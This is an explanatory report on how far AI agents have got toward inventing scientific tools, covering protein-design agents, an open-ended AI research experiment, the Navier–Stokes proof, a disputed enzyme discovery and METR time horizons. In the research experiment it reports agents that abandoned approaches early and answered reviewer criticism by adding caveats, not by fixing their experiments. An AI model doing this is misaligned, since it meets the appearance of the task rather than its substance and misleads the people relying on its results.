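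Other agents have done different parts of this work. In *Agentic AI platforms for autonomous training and rule induction* (2026), separate agents collected data, checked it, designed models and trained them to predict which proteins interact. People chose the problem and specified the agents' roles. The agent in *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) adjusted the alignments of related sequences that go into an existing predictor, guided by the predictor's confidence. This improved average accuracy, but the agent didn't build a new predictor.

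Anthropic also says that Claude has designed protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, treats laboratory validation as what separates a viable discovery from a merely convincing AI result. The binders apparently met that standard, but designing proteins is different from inventing a tool that designs them.

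### Machine-learning research without a score

All these agents had a number to improve, but much of the day-to-day work behind AlphaFold 2 had no such guide, since the team had to decide which ideas deserved months of effort. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has processed before.

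The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra computing for experiments and web access. During the runs, humans only fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable draft. The original authors then graded the papers as conference referees would.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

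But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal unfamiliar data and, when those didn't work, concluded that the model contained no useful signals at all. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000.

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human referees later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning their experiments. DeepMind, by contrast, gave up most of AlphaFold 1's design after winning a contest with it.

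Two papers are a small sample, and the referees knew that an AI had written them. The referees may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with different software. They did not test Astra or any later model, so the newest systems might do better.

Agents have done much better at machine-learning research when they have a fixed target. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human results at training a small language model quickly and at using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. AI-written papers have also passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. One system submitted three papers to a workshop, and one of them scored above the acceptance threshold. NeurIPS has found that about half of its accepted papers would be rejected if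 a second committee reviewed the submissions, so a developer who submits enough papers can expect some to be accepted by luck.

### The companies' own figures

AI companies report faster progress than these experiments suggest. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't mention this contribution in its 81-page technical description of its models.

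In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". By OpenAI's own measurements, the system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, so by its description the intern doesn't do the first stage of an invention.

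Anthropic said the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An increase this large probably reflects a real change in how the company works. But the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the work was, because an agent could lead hundreds of routine experiments without originating an important idea.

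### The Navier–Stokes proof

For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that it can. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had been far from certain that AI would help solve any Millennium Prize Problem even by 2040.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 100 agents first spent 50 hours on a related problem. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes and produced the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

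Mathematicians had chosen the problem long before, and people at OpenAI decided when to attempt it. They began after hearing a rumour that two researchers had solved a related problem, which suggested that the time was right. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to fall. There were also rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof, but Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denied all the allegations.

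Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved on the day of the announcement, when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted the proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it because the 166-page manuscript was so hard to read.

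In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include a Lean proof, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, so the number of new theorems could be lower than 722.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a tool

A computer can check a proof written in Lean, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is much less work than checking 166 pages. A correct proof also covers every case in its statement, even if there are infinitely many.

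Researchers can test a scientific tool only on particular cases. If a new predictor gets 95 of 100 proteins right in a blind test, its true success rate on similar proteins is probably between about 89% and 98%, but the test provides little evidence about unusual proteins that weren't in the sample. Each new test case may also take months of laboratory work.

This affects the search as well as how the final result is judged. Thousands of agents can work on a proof at once because they can check parts of it as they go and discard the ones that fail. An agent inventing a predictor has to train a network to find out whether an idea works, and a good result may come from test data leaking into the training set. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that agents can invent tools in fields where feedback is slow or unreliable. Protein structure prediction was easier than problems in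 many such fields because the Protein Data Bank already held many solved structures.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In the enzyme case, an AI had more freedom to choose what to investigate. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

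Anthropic's biologists told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent found a regular series of DNA repeats beside an enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria, identified its resemblance to CRISPR, and checked the literature for earlier descriptions. Biologists had already identified the enzyme, so the new claim was about the arrangement around its gene.

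Human scientists then ran the experiments, which showed that the virus's repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules. Nobody yet knows what the system does. The work had not been peer-reviewed when Anthropic announced it.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it for coding and writing. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

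Mestre told CNN he couldn't show Anthropic had taken his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's report, he says he finds it more plausible that people had a larger role in guiding the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real shift, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

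If Anthropic's account is right, Claude independently found something that specialists also considered worth years of study. That would be good evidence of scientific judgment, even though Mestre's group found it first, but not of inventing a tool, because the system already existed in nature. People might one day turn it into a gene editor, as they did with CRISPR, but most of the inventing would still have to be done.

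### What time horizons say about a two-year project

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

Extrapolating from this to AlphaFold 2 gives a date that depends on how much work the project took. AlphaFold 2 was a team project that lasted about two years. One person working full time for two years puts in roughly 4,000 hours, which is 250 times as long as 16 hours, or about eight doublings. Anthropic estimates that horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so they would reach 4,000 hours near the end of 2028 if that trend continued. If the team did the equivalent of 17 people's full-time work, the figure would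 be 68,000 hours and the date would move to early 2030.

Neither date is a good forecast of when AI will invent such a tool. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear goals, so success on longer ones would show that a system can keep working without losing track, but not that it can tell which unsolved problem is ready for a solution. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had time and money left when they stopped, so a longer horizon alone might not have fixed their papers.

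Human working time is also a poor measure of difficulty when nobody knows how to do the task. Mathematicians tried for about 90 years to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI's agents solved it in 88 hours. That doesn't give the agents a 90-year time horizon, because they succeeded on one problem and had a reliable way to check their work. Time horizons are more useful for predicting when agents will be able to do the well-defined parts of a long project, such as writing training code or running a planned series of experiments.

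### The evidence for each stage

The table compares the evidence with the seven stages of AlphaFold's invention. It combines results from different systems, so it doesn't show that any one of them could complete several stages in a row.

| Stage | Evidence so far | Best example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Not shown | Claude picked out a promising enzyme system, but people had set the search |
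| Finding data | Partly shown | Agents collected data on protein interactions, using what scientists had already produced |
| Setting a measure | Not shown | People supplied the scores for AlphaEvolve, ERA and AgentFold |
| Inventing the architecture | Partly shown | AlphaEvolve found new algorithms, and AgentFold made small improvements to an existing predictor |
| Running failed experiments | Shown for the engineering, partly shown for learning from failure | AgentFold recorded its failures and used them, but Opus 4.8 gave up on good ideas too early |
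| Validating blind | Shown only for rebuilt tools | Opus 5's version of ProteinMPNN did well on proteins it had not seen |
| Recognising limits | Partly shown | AI reviewers found serious flaws in the NeurIPS papers, but the agents didn't fix them |

The verdict on the first stage is the most open to dispute, because deciding which of 200,000 enzymes deserves attention is, on a small scale, choosing a problem. But DeepMind's researchers could have worked on almost anything, and only the open version of the invention test would give an agent the same freedom.
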